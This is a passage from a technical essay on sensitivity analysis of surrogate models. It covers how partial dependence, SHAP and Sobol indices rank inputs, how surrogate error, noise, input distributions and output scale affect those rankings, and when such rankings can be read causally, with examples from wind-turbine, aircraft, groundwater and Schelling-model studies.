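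Partial dependence places wind direction slightly above wave height, a difference almost certainly too small to meet that condition. Averaged absolute SHAP values instead make wind direction about half as important as wave height. (The paper says that all the measures rank wind direction second, which contradicts its own description of the SHAP result.)

The surrogate's error cannot explain this disagreement, because both scores come from the same surrogate. One likely cause is the interactions between inputs, which are strongest between wave height and wind direction and next strongest between wave height and wind speed. SHAP values include part of each interaction, so wave height's score gains from both and wind direction's mainly from the first. The grid may also contribute. If Palar and colleagues evaluated the curves at evenly spaced values, as the numbers in their three-input example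 suggest, the partial dependence score would give rare wind directions too much weight.

Whichever measure is used, the surrogate's curve for wave height may be wrong. With wave height rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the predicted moment peaks at about −0.7 and 0.7, most strongly when wind direction is large. The turbine may behave this way, or the peaks may come from the surrogate, which is a polynomial of degree five at most. A fourth-degree polynomial can easily produce two such peaks when fitted to a curve of another shape. Running the simulator at a few wave heights between the peaks would show whether the dip there is real.

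Results for the weakest inputs should also be interpreted with caution. The correlation between ICE curves and the partial dependence curve had a standard deviation of only 0.06 for wind speed but 0.44 for wave period and 0.57 for platform direction, although the last two hardly affect the moment. Palar and colleagues warn that such changes of shape may reflect only minor variations. A small surrogate error can completely change the shape of a nearly flat curve.

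A high R² can also overstate a surrogate's accuracy. Palar and colleagues reported an R² of 0.994 for the wing sections, using 6,000 cases for training and 630 for testing. Each of the 510 sections appears at 13 angles of attack. Since 630 is not a multiple of 13, at least one section must be in both sets, and with a random split nearly all of them would be. The R² would then measure how well the surrogate predicts drag at a new angle for a section it was trained on, which is easier than predicting the drag of a new section.

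### Variances from the surrogate's own formula

With some surrogates, the analyst can compute the variances without drawing any curves. For a polynomial chaos expansion, squared coefficients are enough, as in the product example. Panin gives the general formulas:

S_j = (sum of squared coefficients of polynomials in X_j alone) / (sum of all squared coefficients except the constant's)

T_j = (sum of squared coefficients of all polynomials that contain X_j) / (the same denominator)

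Suppose the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.3 for two polynomials in X_1, 0.4 for one in X_2, and 0.2 for one in both. The squares are 0.64, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, which sum to 0.93. The first-order index of X_1 is 0.73/0.93 ≈ 0.78, and its total index is 0.77/0.93 ≈ 0.83.

The partial dependence curve of X_1 is the sum of the constant and the polynomial terms in X_1 alone, because all other terms average to zero over the remaining inputs. The formula therefore gives the surrogate's exact partial dependence variance, without the bias of a finite background sample, but it does not correct errors in the coefficients. The expected square of an estimated coefficient is the true square plus the variance of the estimate, so random errors make inert inputs look active.

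In 2004, Oakley and O'Hagan showed how to compute the variances and their uncertainty when the surrogate is a Gaussian process. Averaging a random function from the fitted process over all inputs except X_j gives a random curve that is also a Gaussian process, with a known mean and covariance. With independent inputs and a suitable covariance function, the calculation needs only one- and two-dimensional integrals.

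Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, compared two ways of using this result. The simpler one takes the variance of the average prediction's curve. The other averages the variance over all the random curves, which adds the uncertainty about the curve's shape. The second was less variable from one training set to another, especially when the surrogate explained less than 80% of the variance. It also yields an interval:

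1. Compute the mean and covariance of the random curve at closely spaced values of the input.
2. Draw many curves from that distribution.
3. Compute the variance of each curve and divide it by the expected output variance.
4. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a 90% interval.

Marrel and colleagues checked the intervals on functions with known indices, using 100 training sets of each size. For inputs with large indices, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time once the surrogate's R² exceeded about 0.8, and they considered the intervals useful above 0.6. For inputs with indices near zero, the intervals were unreliable at every sample size. When the true index is exactly zero, the interval can never contain it, because every simulated curve has some variance and the method cuts off the lowest 5% of the simulated values. An interval that starts at zero could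 contain it.

In their practical example, Marrel and colleagues simulated radioactive strontium spreading through groundwater from a waste site in Russia, with 20 uncertain inputs and 300 runs. A selection procedure kept three inputs: how strongly the upper soil layer binds strontium, how much rainwater infiltrates, and how permeable the upper layer is. The Gaussian process had a cross-validated R² of 0.92, and the three inputs' first-order indices summed to nearly 90%. The indices' 90% intervals barely overlapped, so Marrel and colleagues considered the order well determined. The worst-case rule would have required a gap of 0.40 output standard deviations.

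The intervals are this much narrower because they assume the Gaussian process describes the simulator well. They treat its fitted parameters as known and leave out the uncertainty about the 17 discarded inputs. Indices from boosted trees fitted to the same problem fell outside all the intervals. Marrel and colleagues reasonably trust the Gaussian process more, because the trees had an R² of only 0.83, but the intervals still do not account for the choice of surrogate.

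To compare two inputs, the analyst should compute both curves from each randomly drawn function and count how often the first has the larger variance. If it does in 97% of draws, the probability of that order is 97% under the model. Separate intervals for the two variances can overlap even when the order is nearly certain, because the errors in the two curves may be correlated.

### Refitting the aircraft surrogate

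Polynomial expansions and tree ensembles do not usually come with such a distribution. The general alternative is the bootstrap, which Palar and colleagues recommend for future work. The analyst resamples the simulator runs, fits a new surrogate to each sample, and recomputes the variances and the ranking. The spread of the results shows how much the ranking depends on which runs are in the training set.

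Saves and colleagues tested a surrogate for DRAGON, a concept for a hybrid-electric airliner with many small electric fans. The surrogate predicts the fuel needed for a mission from ten continuous inputs, such as wing sweep, and two categorical ones, the electrical architecture (17 options) and the engine layout (two options). Each run of the original model takes two to five minutes. They compressed the inputs into three combined variables, fitted a Gaussian process to 300 of 1,000 runs, and tested it on the other 700.

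The root mean squared error was 1.42%, but the paper does not state what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of average fuel mass, what it implies for the ranking depends on how much fuel mass varies between designs. If the standard deviation of fuel mass is 15% of the average, R² is about 0.99. If it is 5%, R² is about 0.92, which would not meet Palar and colleagues' threshold.

The pressure ratio of the fans and the sweep of the wing had the most influence. Fuel mass fell as sweep increased to about 30 degrees and then rose again. Takeoff distance and three dimensions of the horizontal tail together accounted for less than 1% of the total importance. Some of their partial dependence curves still rose and fell, which Saves and colleagues attribute to the surrogate.

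The intervals come from 100 bootstrap samples with repeated runs removed, so each new surrogate used about 63% of the original 300 runs. This can make the intervals too narrow. For a statistic that behaves like an average, estimates from random subsets of this size vary only about three quarters as much as estimates from new sets of 300 runs. But a surrogate's accuracy can also fall sharply with fewer runs, which widens the intervals, so it is hard to know how far off they are.

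The electrical architecture ranked much higher on averaged SHAP values than on partial dependence. Saves and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule for scoring categorical inputs on partial dependence, which divides the range of the curve by four, and they recommend trusting SHAP. The rule is only part of the explanation. If the 17 architectures were equally common and their average fuel masses evenly spaced, the rule would understate the standard deviation by 18%. For the two-level engine layout, it would understate the standard deviation by half. The SHAP values also include shares of interactions, which may account for the rest of the difference.

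A range has another weakness here, since it depends only on the two most extreme categories. Architectures 10 and 15 appeared to need the least fuel, and 8 and 9 the most. The surrogate's uncertainty was unusually high for architectures 1, 8, 10, 15 and 17, which Saves and colleagues attribute to too few training runs (300 runs across 17 architectures, or about 18 each on average). The score for architecture therefore depends on some of the least certain predictions in the study. The variance over all 17 averages would depend less on any one of them.

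### Sixteen surrogates for one simulator

Bootstrap refits share the assumptions of their model family, so if a straight line is the wrong model, a hundred refitted lines will all be wrong in the same way. Saves and colleagues therefore also compare different kinds of surrogates. They warn of the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models give different explanations.

For independent inputs, the error bound limits this effect. Two surrogates with an R² of 0.95 each differ from the simulator by at most 0.22 output standard deviations, so they differ from each other by at most 0.45. The standard deviations of their curves for any input also differ by at most 0.45. At an R² of 0.99, the limit is 0.20. Surrogates this accurate can rank inputs of similar importance differently, but an input cannot dominate one surrogate and have no effect in the other. This limit does not hold for correlated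 inputs, because models that agree near the data can still disagree elsewhere.

The test case is Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents of several types live on a square grid and move to a random empty cell when too many neighbours are of other types. The five inputs are the number of types, population density, intolerance, grid size and the distance at which residents notice neighbours. The first output is whether all residents stop moving within 1,000 rounds. The second, sparsity, is the average ratio of unlike neighbours and empty cells to neighbours of the same type.

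Saves and colleagues ran 200 combinations of inputs five times each, which took about a day and a half. They fitted 16 types of surrogate to 50 of the combinations and tested them on the other 150. They compared how the surrogates ranked the inputs by absolute SHAP value, and a clustering algorithm divided the surrogates into two groups. The table shows the test errors for half of the surrogates.

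| Surrogate | Root mean squared error for sparsity | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables | 4.31 | First |
| Quadratic polynomial | 6.35 | First |
| Random forest | 6.86 | First |
| Polynomial chaos | 7.84 | Second |
| Gaussian process | 8.22 | First |
| Single decision tree | 8.34 | Second |
| Linear regression | 8.56 | First |
| k-nearest neighbours | 11.75 | Second |

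In the first group, intolerance was the main influence on whether the residents settled, and density was the main influence on sparsity. The second group gave more weight to other inputs, such as grid size for sparsity. Saves and colleagues conclude that such explanations usually reveal more about the chosen surrogate than about Schelling's model.

The two groups are not equally accurate, however. Across all 16 surrogates, the average error for sparsity was 7.1 in the first group and 10.3 in the second. The best evidence for the Rashomon effect is in the middle of the table, where polynomial chaos and the decision tree have about the same error as the Gaussian process and linear regression but belong to the other group. Even so, polynomial chaos and the decision tree were worse at predicting whether the residents would settle.

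Saves and colleagues also tested whether surrogates with similar predictions had similar explanations. The correlations between the two kinds of similarity were positive for every pair of measures, ranging from 0.27 to 0.92. This is expected from the bound and suggests that much of the disagreement came from poor surrogates. The k-nearest-neighbours model, which made most inputs look important, had the largest error. If its inputs were not put on a common scale, grid size would also have dominated its distances, because grid size varies by 30 units and density by less than one.

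Agreement between surrogates is weaker evidence when they share training data. All 16 were trained on the same 50 combinations, so none could capture a threshold that those runs missed. Plots of the raw results from the full set of 1,000 runs provide some reassurance, because they also suggest that intolerance and density are important.

### Simulators that give a different answer each time

Schelling's model starts from random positions, so repeated runs with the same inputs give different results. The function of interest is the average output at each combination of inputs, and each run gives that average plus noise. Of the 200 combinations, 16 settled in some runs but not in others.

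A surrogate that fits the noise gives inert inputs partial dependence curves that are not flat. In a polynomial expansion fitted by least squares to n well-spread runs, each coefficient has a variance of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 30% of the output variance and the expansion has four polynomials for an inert input. With 50 runs, that input appears to account for 4 × 0.3/50, or 2.4%, of the output variance. Repeating each run five times and averaging the results reduces this to about 0.5%. More flexible surrogates can fit the noise more closely.

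Noise also reduces the gain from extra runs. Panin derived upper limits on the mean squared error of an index for several kinds of polynomial. For a periodic function of five inputs with smoothness of order five (roughly, five derivatives), doubling the number of runs divides the limit by nearly four without noise but by only about 1.6 with noise.

The validation error also needs adjusting, because the squared difference between a prediction and a noisy run includes both the surrogate's error and the noise. If the surrogate leaves 10% of the variance unexplained and noise, estimated from repeated runs, accounts for 8%, the surrogate's own error is about 2%, and the bound should use that figure.

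Saves and colleagues consider five repeats sufficient for Schelling's model. They report that sparsity varied by about 22.5% of its average between repeats, and that the standard error of the mean was about 4%. With that much variation, five repeats would give a standard error of about 10%, unless they averaged the two figures differently. Results were also less stable at low densities and on small grids, where extra repeats would help most.

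They mapped the uncertainty by fitting one random forest to the output and a second to the size of the first one's errors. Disagreement among the first forest's trees represents uncertainty about the surrogate, and the second forest's predictions represent noise. But the first forest's errors can come from both, so the variance between repeated runs is a better measure of the noise.

### Settling a disputed rank

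The cheapest check uses validation runs that the engineer already has. For each run, the engineer subtracts the surrogate's prediction from the simulator's output and multiplies this residual by the height of the disputed input's curve, measured from the curve's average. If the product is positive on average, the surrogate understates the effect. With independent inputs, a good approximation to the corrected value is

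corrected standard deviation = standard deviation of the surrogate's curve + (average product) / (standard deviation of the surrogate's curve)

With 500 validation runs and an R² of 0.97, as in the wind-turbine study, the corrected difference between two inputs would have a standard error of about 0.011 output standard deviations, while the worst-case rule required a gap of 0.24. The correction misses errors that are unrelated to the curve's shape. These errors can only make the true curve more variable, and a plot of the residuals against the input would reveal a large one. The method does not work for a nearly flat curve, because the formula divides by the curve's standard deviation.

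If the order is still unclear, the engineer can refit the surrogate to resampled runs and count how often each input ranks higher. The engineer should repeat this test with several surrogate families, leaving out any that predict clearly worse than the rest. For a stochastic simulator, the engineer should keep all repeats of an input combination together when resampling, as Saves and colleagues did for Schelling's model. Otherwise the resampled sets contain uneven numbers of repeats.

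New simulator runs provide the strongest evidence. For wind direction and wave height, the engineer could run the simulator at five values of each input in each of 20 background cases, which takes 200 runs. At each value, the average of the simulator's output minus the surrogate's estimates the error in the surrogate's curve, and adding this average to the curve corrects it at that point. If the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.17, each correction has a standard error of about 0.04, both measured in output standard deviations. If the error involves little interaction with the disputed input, most of the remaining uncertainty cancels in the comparison.

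The engineer can also place runs where the surrogate is least certain, such as in DRAGON's architectures 8, 10 and 15. These runs improve the surrogate, but they don't follow the input distribution, so the engineer should keep a separate random sample for measuring R².

An analyst with house-price records cannot request new runs and usually cannot separate noise in the prices from error in the model, so the unexplained variance gives only a loose upper limit on the model's error. The analyst can still refit the model and try other model families, and should report a tie when the results disagree about the order of two inputs.

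## What a high rank says about influence

The ranking depends on the distribution chosen for each input and the scale chosen for the output, even when the surrogate is perfect and every index is calculated exactly. The ranking also describes a model, and changing the same input in the real world may have a different effect.

### The assumed input distributions

A variance score reflects both how strongly the output responds to an input and how widely that input varies. Suppose f = 3X_1 + 5X_2, where the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first-order variances are 9/12 = 0.75 for X_1 and 25/12 ≈ 2.08 for X_2, so X_2 ranks first. If an engineer decides that X_1 could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, its first-order variance rises to 3.00 and X_1 ranks first, although the formula is the same. A high rank can therefore mean that an input has a strong effect or that its value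 is uncertain.

When inputs interact, the distribution of one input also affects the score of another. In the product example, Y = X_1 × X_2, the two inputs tie. If X_2 varies between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, its spread is the same, but X_1 accounts for 87% of the output variance and X_2 for only 10%. This happens because the average slope in X_1 is the mean of X_2, which rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

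Taking an input's logarithm doesn't change its first-order index or its Shapley effect, because anyone who knows log X_1 also knows X_1. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) shows this for a wider family of measures. But spreading the input's values evenly over a logarithmic scale changes its distribution, which can change both measures. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of the values are above 0.01 if the rate is uniform, but only a third are if its logarithm is uniform.

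Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a way to test how much the total indices depend on the assumed distribution. It needs no new model runs:

1. Fit a regression tree to the existing runs, which divides the input space into boxes with at least 50 runs each.
2. For each box, estimate whether giving it more probability would raise or lower the total index of a chosen input.
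3. Increase the density in the boxes that raise the index and reduce it in the others, or do the reverse.
4. Reweight the runs to match the new density, and recompute all the indices.
5. Try larger changes until the relative sampling error of some index exceeds 1.5 times its original value.

They repeat this for every input and report the largest changes. In one test with uniform inputs, the method could raise or lower the density in each box by about a third before rescaling.

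The main example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. Three coefficients varied by 3% either side of their usual values, and three starting values varied by 20%. The coefficients ρ and β had the largest total indices, but their order was uncertain, so an engineer could not say which matters more. One starting value had a negligible index even when the distribution changed, so an engineer could safely fix it.

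A stable result can also mean that the test barely changed the distribution. When Hart and Gremaud gave that starting value a distribution concentrated at the low end, all the indices at first looked robust. The method can change the density in each box by no more than the lowest density there, which was close to zero in every box because the tree had never split on this input. After they also divided the boxes along this input, the indices changed more.

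The method cannot extend an input's range, so it would not reveal the reversal in the first example. An engineer with a surrogate can check for such a reversal by recomputing the variances over several plausible ranges, if the training runs cover them.

In observational data, the distribution comes from the sample, so a common value counts for more than a rare one. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* argues that this is right for choosing the inputs of a predictive model but not for measuring an effect. In its example of bulldozer auction prices, the price keeps falling as a machine gets older, which is useful for a business to know, but most of the cases used to validate a model will be newer machines. The paper therefore defines two scores from the average height of an effect curve. "Importance" weights each value by its frequency, and "impact" weights all distinct values equally.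 Equal weights distort a first-order index, as in the example of houses with extra kitchens, but they suit an analyst who wants to know how much the output changes across an input's possible values.

### The scale of the output

Taking logarithms turns Y = X_1 × X_2 into log Y = log X_1 + log X_2, which has no interaction. Each input's first-order and total indices are then both 1/2, compared with 3/7 and 4/7 on the original scale.

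Taking the logarithm of the output can also reverse a ranking. For example, the output could be the product of two independent inputs, X_1, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and X_2, whose logarithm is normally distributed with variance 0.5. On the original scale, each input's first-order variance is proportional to its variance divided by its squared mean. This ratio is 0.33 for X_1 and 0.65 for X_2, so X_2 ranks first. On the logarithmic scale, the first-order variances are 1 for X_1 and 0.5 for X_2, so X_1 ranks first. The logarithm compresses the high values of X_2 and stretches the values of X_1 near zero.

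The original scale suits decisions about absolute amounts, such as a total cost, and the logarithmic scale suits decisions about percentage changes. Zhu and Apley's bike-rental scores are on the logarithmic scale, so a change from 10 to 20 bikes at night counts as much as a change from 500 to 1,000 during rush hour.

Analysts often transform an output to get more accurate estimates. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, found that transforming the output let estimates converge in cases where they otherwise would not. But they warn that conclusions can be misleading if the sensitivity measure itself changes with the transformation. First-order and total indices stay the same only if the analyst shifts the output or multiplies it by a constant. According to *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015), measures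 based on certain distances between probability distributions stay the same under any smooth, reversible transformation.

### When variance is the wrong summary

Variance squares each output's distance from the mean, so a few extreme outputs can determine the ranking. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) examines an output with a heavy tail. The first-order index put wind speed more than 50% ahead of humidity. Of three measures that compare whole distributions, mutual information and PAWN put humidity first, while Borgonovo's delta put wind speed first by a smaller margin. Fixing wind speed removed the heavy tail and most of the variance.

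The paper warns that the variance-based ranking may mislead, but whether it does depends on the decision. Wind speed's large lead is justified if the rare, fast-spreading fires cause most of the damage, while the extreme cases shouldn't dominate the ranking for a planner who cares about ordinary fires.

Variance can also give too little weight to extremes. Suppose the total load on a tower is the sum of an everyday load, uniform between 0 and 10, and an independent gust that adds 20 in 1% of cases. The tower fails when the total load exceeds 15. The everyday load accounts for 68% of the variance in total load and the gust for 32%, yet the tower fails exactly when a gust occurs.

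The engineer can correct this by changing the output to 1 if the tower fails and 0 otherwise. The gust's first-order index is then 1, and the partial dependence curve for the everyday load is flat. But a surrogate fitted to 300 random runs would have only about three gusts in its training data, so the engineer should add runs near and above the limit.

*On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes a more general solution, in which the analyst chooses which feature of the output to study, such as its 95th percentile. A quantile-oriented index replaces the squared error used in the first-order index with a penalty that is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the chosen percentile.

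Another option is to measure how much an input changes the whole distribution of the output, as Borgonovo's delta does. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) uses it to avoid the assumption that variance describes the uncertainty well enough. The formula is

δ_j = ½ E[∫ |p(y) − p(y | X_j)| dy]

where p(y) is the density of the output when all the inputs vary, and p(y | X_j) is its density when X_j is known. To picture the calculation, draw both densities, take half the area between them, and average the result over the values of X_j. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends the definition to outputs without a density, such as failure or no failure. Delta lies between 0 and 1, is zero only if the output is independent of X_j, and remains valid for correlated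 inputs.

In the three-input example, y = 0.2X_1 + 5sX_2, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of X_3, delta detects the influence of X_2 but misses that of X_3. Knowing X_2 restricts the output to two narrow intervals, so its delta is about 0.92, even though its partial dependence curve is flat. The delta of X_1 is only about 0.01. The delta of X_3 is exactly zero because the output has the same distribution whether s is +1 or −1. Delta can therefore miss an input that acts only through interactions, whereas the total index would detect it.

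Delta also doesn't measure how much uncertainty an input could remove. In this example, learning X_2 changes the distribution of the output almost completely but leaves its variance the same on average. *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy* (2024) criticizes existing distribution-based measures for this and proposes an alternative that reflects the size of the uncertainty and can still handle highly skewed outputs.

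### Causes in the model and in the world

In a simulator, the engineer can change one input and leave the others alone, so any change in the output is an effect of that input. The partial dependence curve gives the average output when that input is set to each value. Whether a real tower would respond the same way depends on the physics in the simulator.

Some simulators draw one input from a distribution that depends on other inputs. In Hirono and Goda's flood model, for example, two parameters set the distribution of river flows. The partial dependence curves for these parameters are flat because they are computed with that distribution held fixed, but changing either parameter and rerunning the whole simulation would change the water level.

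In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) distinguish three meanings of an input's importance: its effect on the fitted function, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and the change in the real outcome if somebody changed the input. Partial dependence variance measures the first. It also measures the third if the partial dependence curve is a causal effect, and the paper gives a condition for this.

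They noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects from observational data:

E[Y | do(X_j = x)] = average over X_−j of E[Y | X_j = x, X_−j]

The left-hand side is the average outcome if somebody sets X_j to x. If the fitted model accurately predicts the average outcome for given inputs, the right-hand side is its partial dependence curve. The two sides are equal if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion:

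- None of them is an effect of X_j, direct or indirect.
- They block every back-door path between X_j and the outcome. A back-door path is a chain of causal links that starts with an arrow into X_j, for example from a common cause of X_j and the outcome.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on the Boston housing data, using the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air as the input. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these inputs block every back-door path. Under those assumptions, the partial dependence curve shows the effect of pollution on house prices. In three kinds of tree ensemble, predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 in the data's units, and then fell. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the fall is causal or the result of a common cause missing from the data.

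The first part of the criterion often fails. In data on 398 car models, country of origin affects engine size, and American cars had engines more than twice as large on average as Japanese cars. The Japanese cars also used much less fuel. When Zhao and Hastie held engine size and the other inputs fixed, most of the difference in fuel use disappeared. The remaining difference estimates the direct effect of origin and leaves out its effect through engine size.

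A ranking compares all the inputs, so the first part of the criterion has to hold for every one of them, which means that no input may cause another. If one does, its partial dependence variance generally leaves out the part of its effect that passes through the other input.

Zhu and Apley illustrate the danger of causal readings with an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about scurvy among sailors. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but boiling breaks down the vitamin, so boiled citrus juice didn't protect sailors. A model that predicts scurvy from citrus consumption alone suggests that citrus itself prevents it. A model that included vitamin C would probably have identified the right cause.

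Adding vitamin C intake to the model would make the partial dependence curve for citrus nearly flat, because citrus protects only through its vitamin C. The curve would correctly describe the direct effect of citrus, but a captain who stopped buying lemons because of it would endanger the crew. The model would no longer satisfy the first part of the criterion, because vitamin C intake is an effect of eating citrus. Zhu and Apley present their scores as measures of direct effects on the fitted function, which can guide follow-up studies of what influences the inputs.

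Even deciding which inputs influence a model's predictions can require causal knowledge. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) gives an example with fair coins scored ±1, in which the model's prediction equals X_2. If X_1 and X_2 are tossed separately, X_1 has no influence on the prediction, but if X_2 is the product of X_1 and a third, hidden coin, flipping X_1 also flips the prediction. X_1 and X_2 are independent in both cases, so data on the two inputs can't show which case holds. Zhao concludes that partial dependence and ALE plots both have causal interpretations, but only under assumptions about how the inputs affect each other.

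Zhao and Hastie recommend using the curves to suggest causal hypotheses, and testing these with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Which input to study, fix or control

Sensitivity analysts often define the decision, which they call the "setting", before choosing a measure for it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, describe two common settings. In factor prioritisation, the analyst looks for the most important inputs, and in factor fixing, for inputs to hold constant.

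The first-order index is the natural measure for choosing one input to study further, but it assumes that the study will reveal the input's exact value, which few studies do. Suppose that in the example f = 3X_1 + 5X_2, with both inputs between 0 and 1, one study could halve the range of X_1 and another, at the same cost, could narrow the range of X_2 by 10%. The first study would remove 0.56 of the output variance and the second only 0.40, although X_2 has the higher rank. The engineer should compare how much variance each study can remove for its cost.

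The total index is the better guide for deciding whether to fix an input, since it includes interactions. With independent inputs, it is zero only if the output doesn't depend on the input. *What about totals?* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2013) recommends it for finding uninfluential inputs for this reason. Hart and Gremaud add that the index should stay small when the input distribution changes, because otherwise the simplified model may miss variation that matters under another distribution.

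Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, estimate total indices from observational data without a fitted model by comparing the outcomes of cases with similar values of the other inputs. The score estimates how much the best possible R² would fall without the input, so it doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of model. It still measures prediction and doesn't show what would happen if somebody changed the input.

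Controlling an input is a different problem, because the designer chooses its value. Saves and colleagues distinguish design factors, which a designer can set, from noise factors, such as manufacturing errors and weather. A good design performs well and is insensitive to the noise factors. Ranking all the inputs together can hide the setting that produces such a design.

Suppose the error in a product's length is D × N, where D is a machine setting between 0 and 1, and N is a manufacturing disturbance uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The partial dependence curve of D is flat because N averages zero, so D ranks last. But setting D to zero removes the error. A designer can find such settings by plotting both the average output and its variance against each design factor, with the noise factors varying as they would in use. For a model fitted to observational data, both plots are a reliable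 guide only if the design factor's effects are causal.

### One field or two

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis. Their main evidence is that machine-learning researchers redeveloped much of what sensitivity analysts already had. Partial dependence resembles the one-input terms of a decomposition long used in sensitivity analysis, and researchers in the two fields developed Shapley-based measures separately. They also criticise machine-learning researchers for often defining "importance" by the method used to measure it, so that scores from different methods can't be compared.

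*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) presents global sensitivity analysis as a way of explaining machine-learning models, which places it within the newer field of explainable AI. In their 2026 survey, Palar and colleagues describe surrogate modelling and explainable AI as largely separate fields that should work together. They warn that standard explanation methods often work poorly on engineering problems, for example when inputs are highly correlated or the system changes over time.

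Saves and colleagues see sensitivity analysis and explanation methods as complementary because sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the output variance, whereas explanation methods show the direction and shape of an effect or account for a single prediction. But the two overlap even in the work of Saves and colleagues, who use the variance of a partial dependence curve as a sensitivity measure and the curve itself as an explanation. Palar and colleagues also compute sensitivity scores for engineers from ICE curves, a type of machine-learning plot.

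The mathematics supports Scholbeck and colleagues, at least for the methods discussed here. The practical differences come mainly from correlated inputs in observational data. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge this and note that explanations based on extrapolation may not reflect anything in the real world.

They treat an explanation as the output of a larger system, whose inputs include the model and the data used to explain it. They propose checking how a partial dependence curve changes with the choice of background cases. An analyst who already refits the model to test a ranking could also vary the input ranges and the output scale at the same time.
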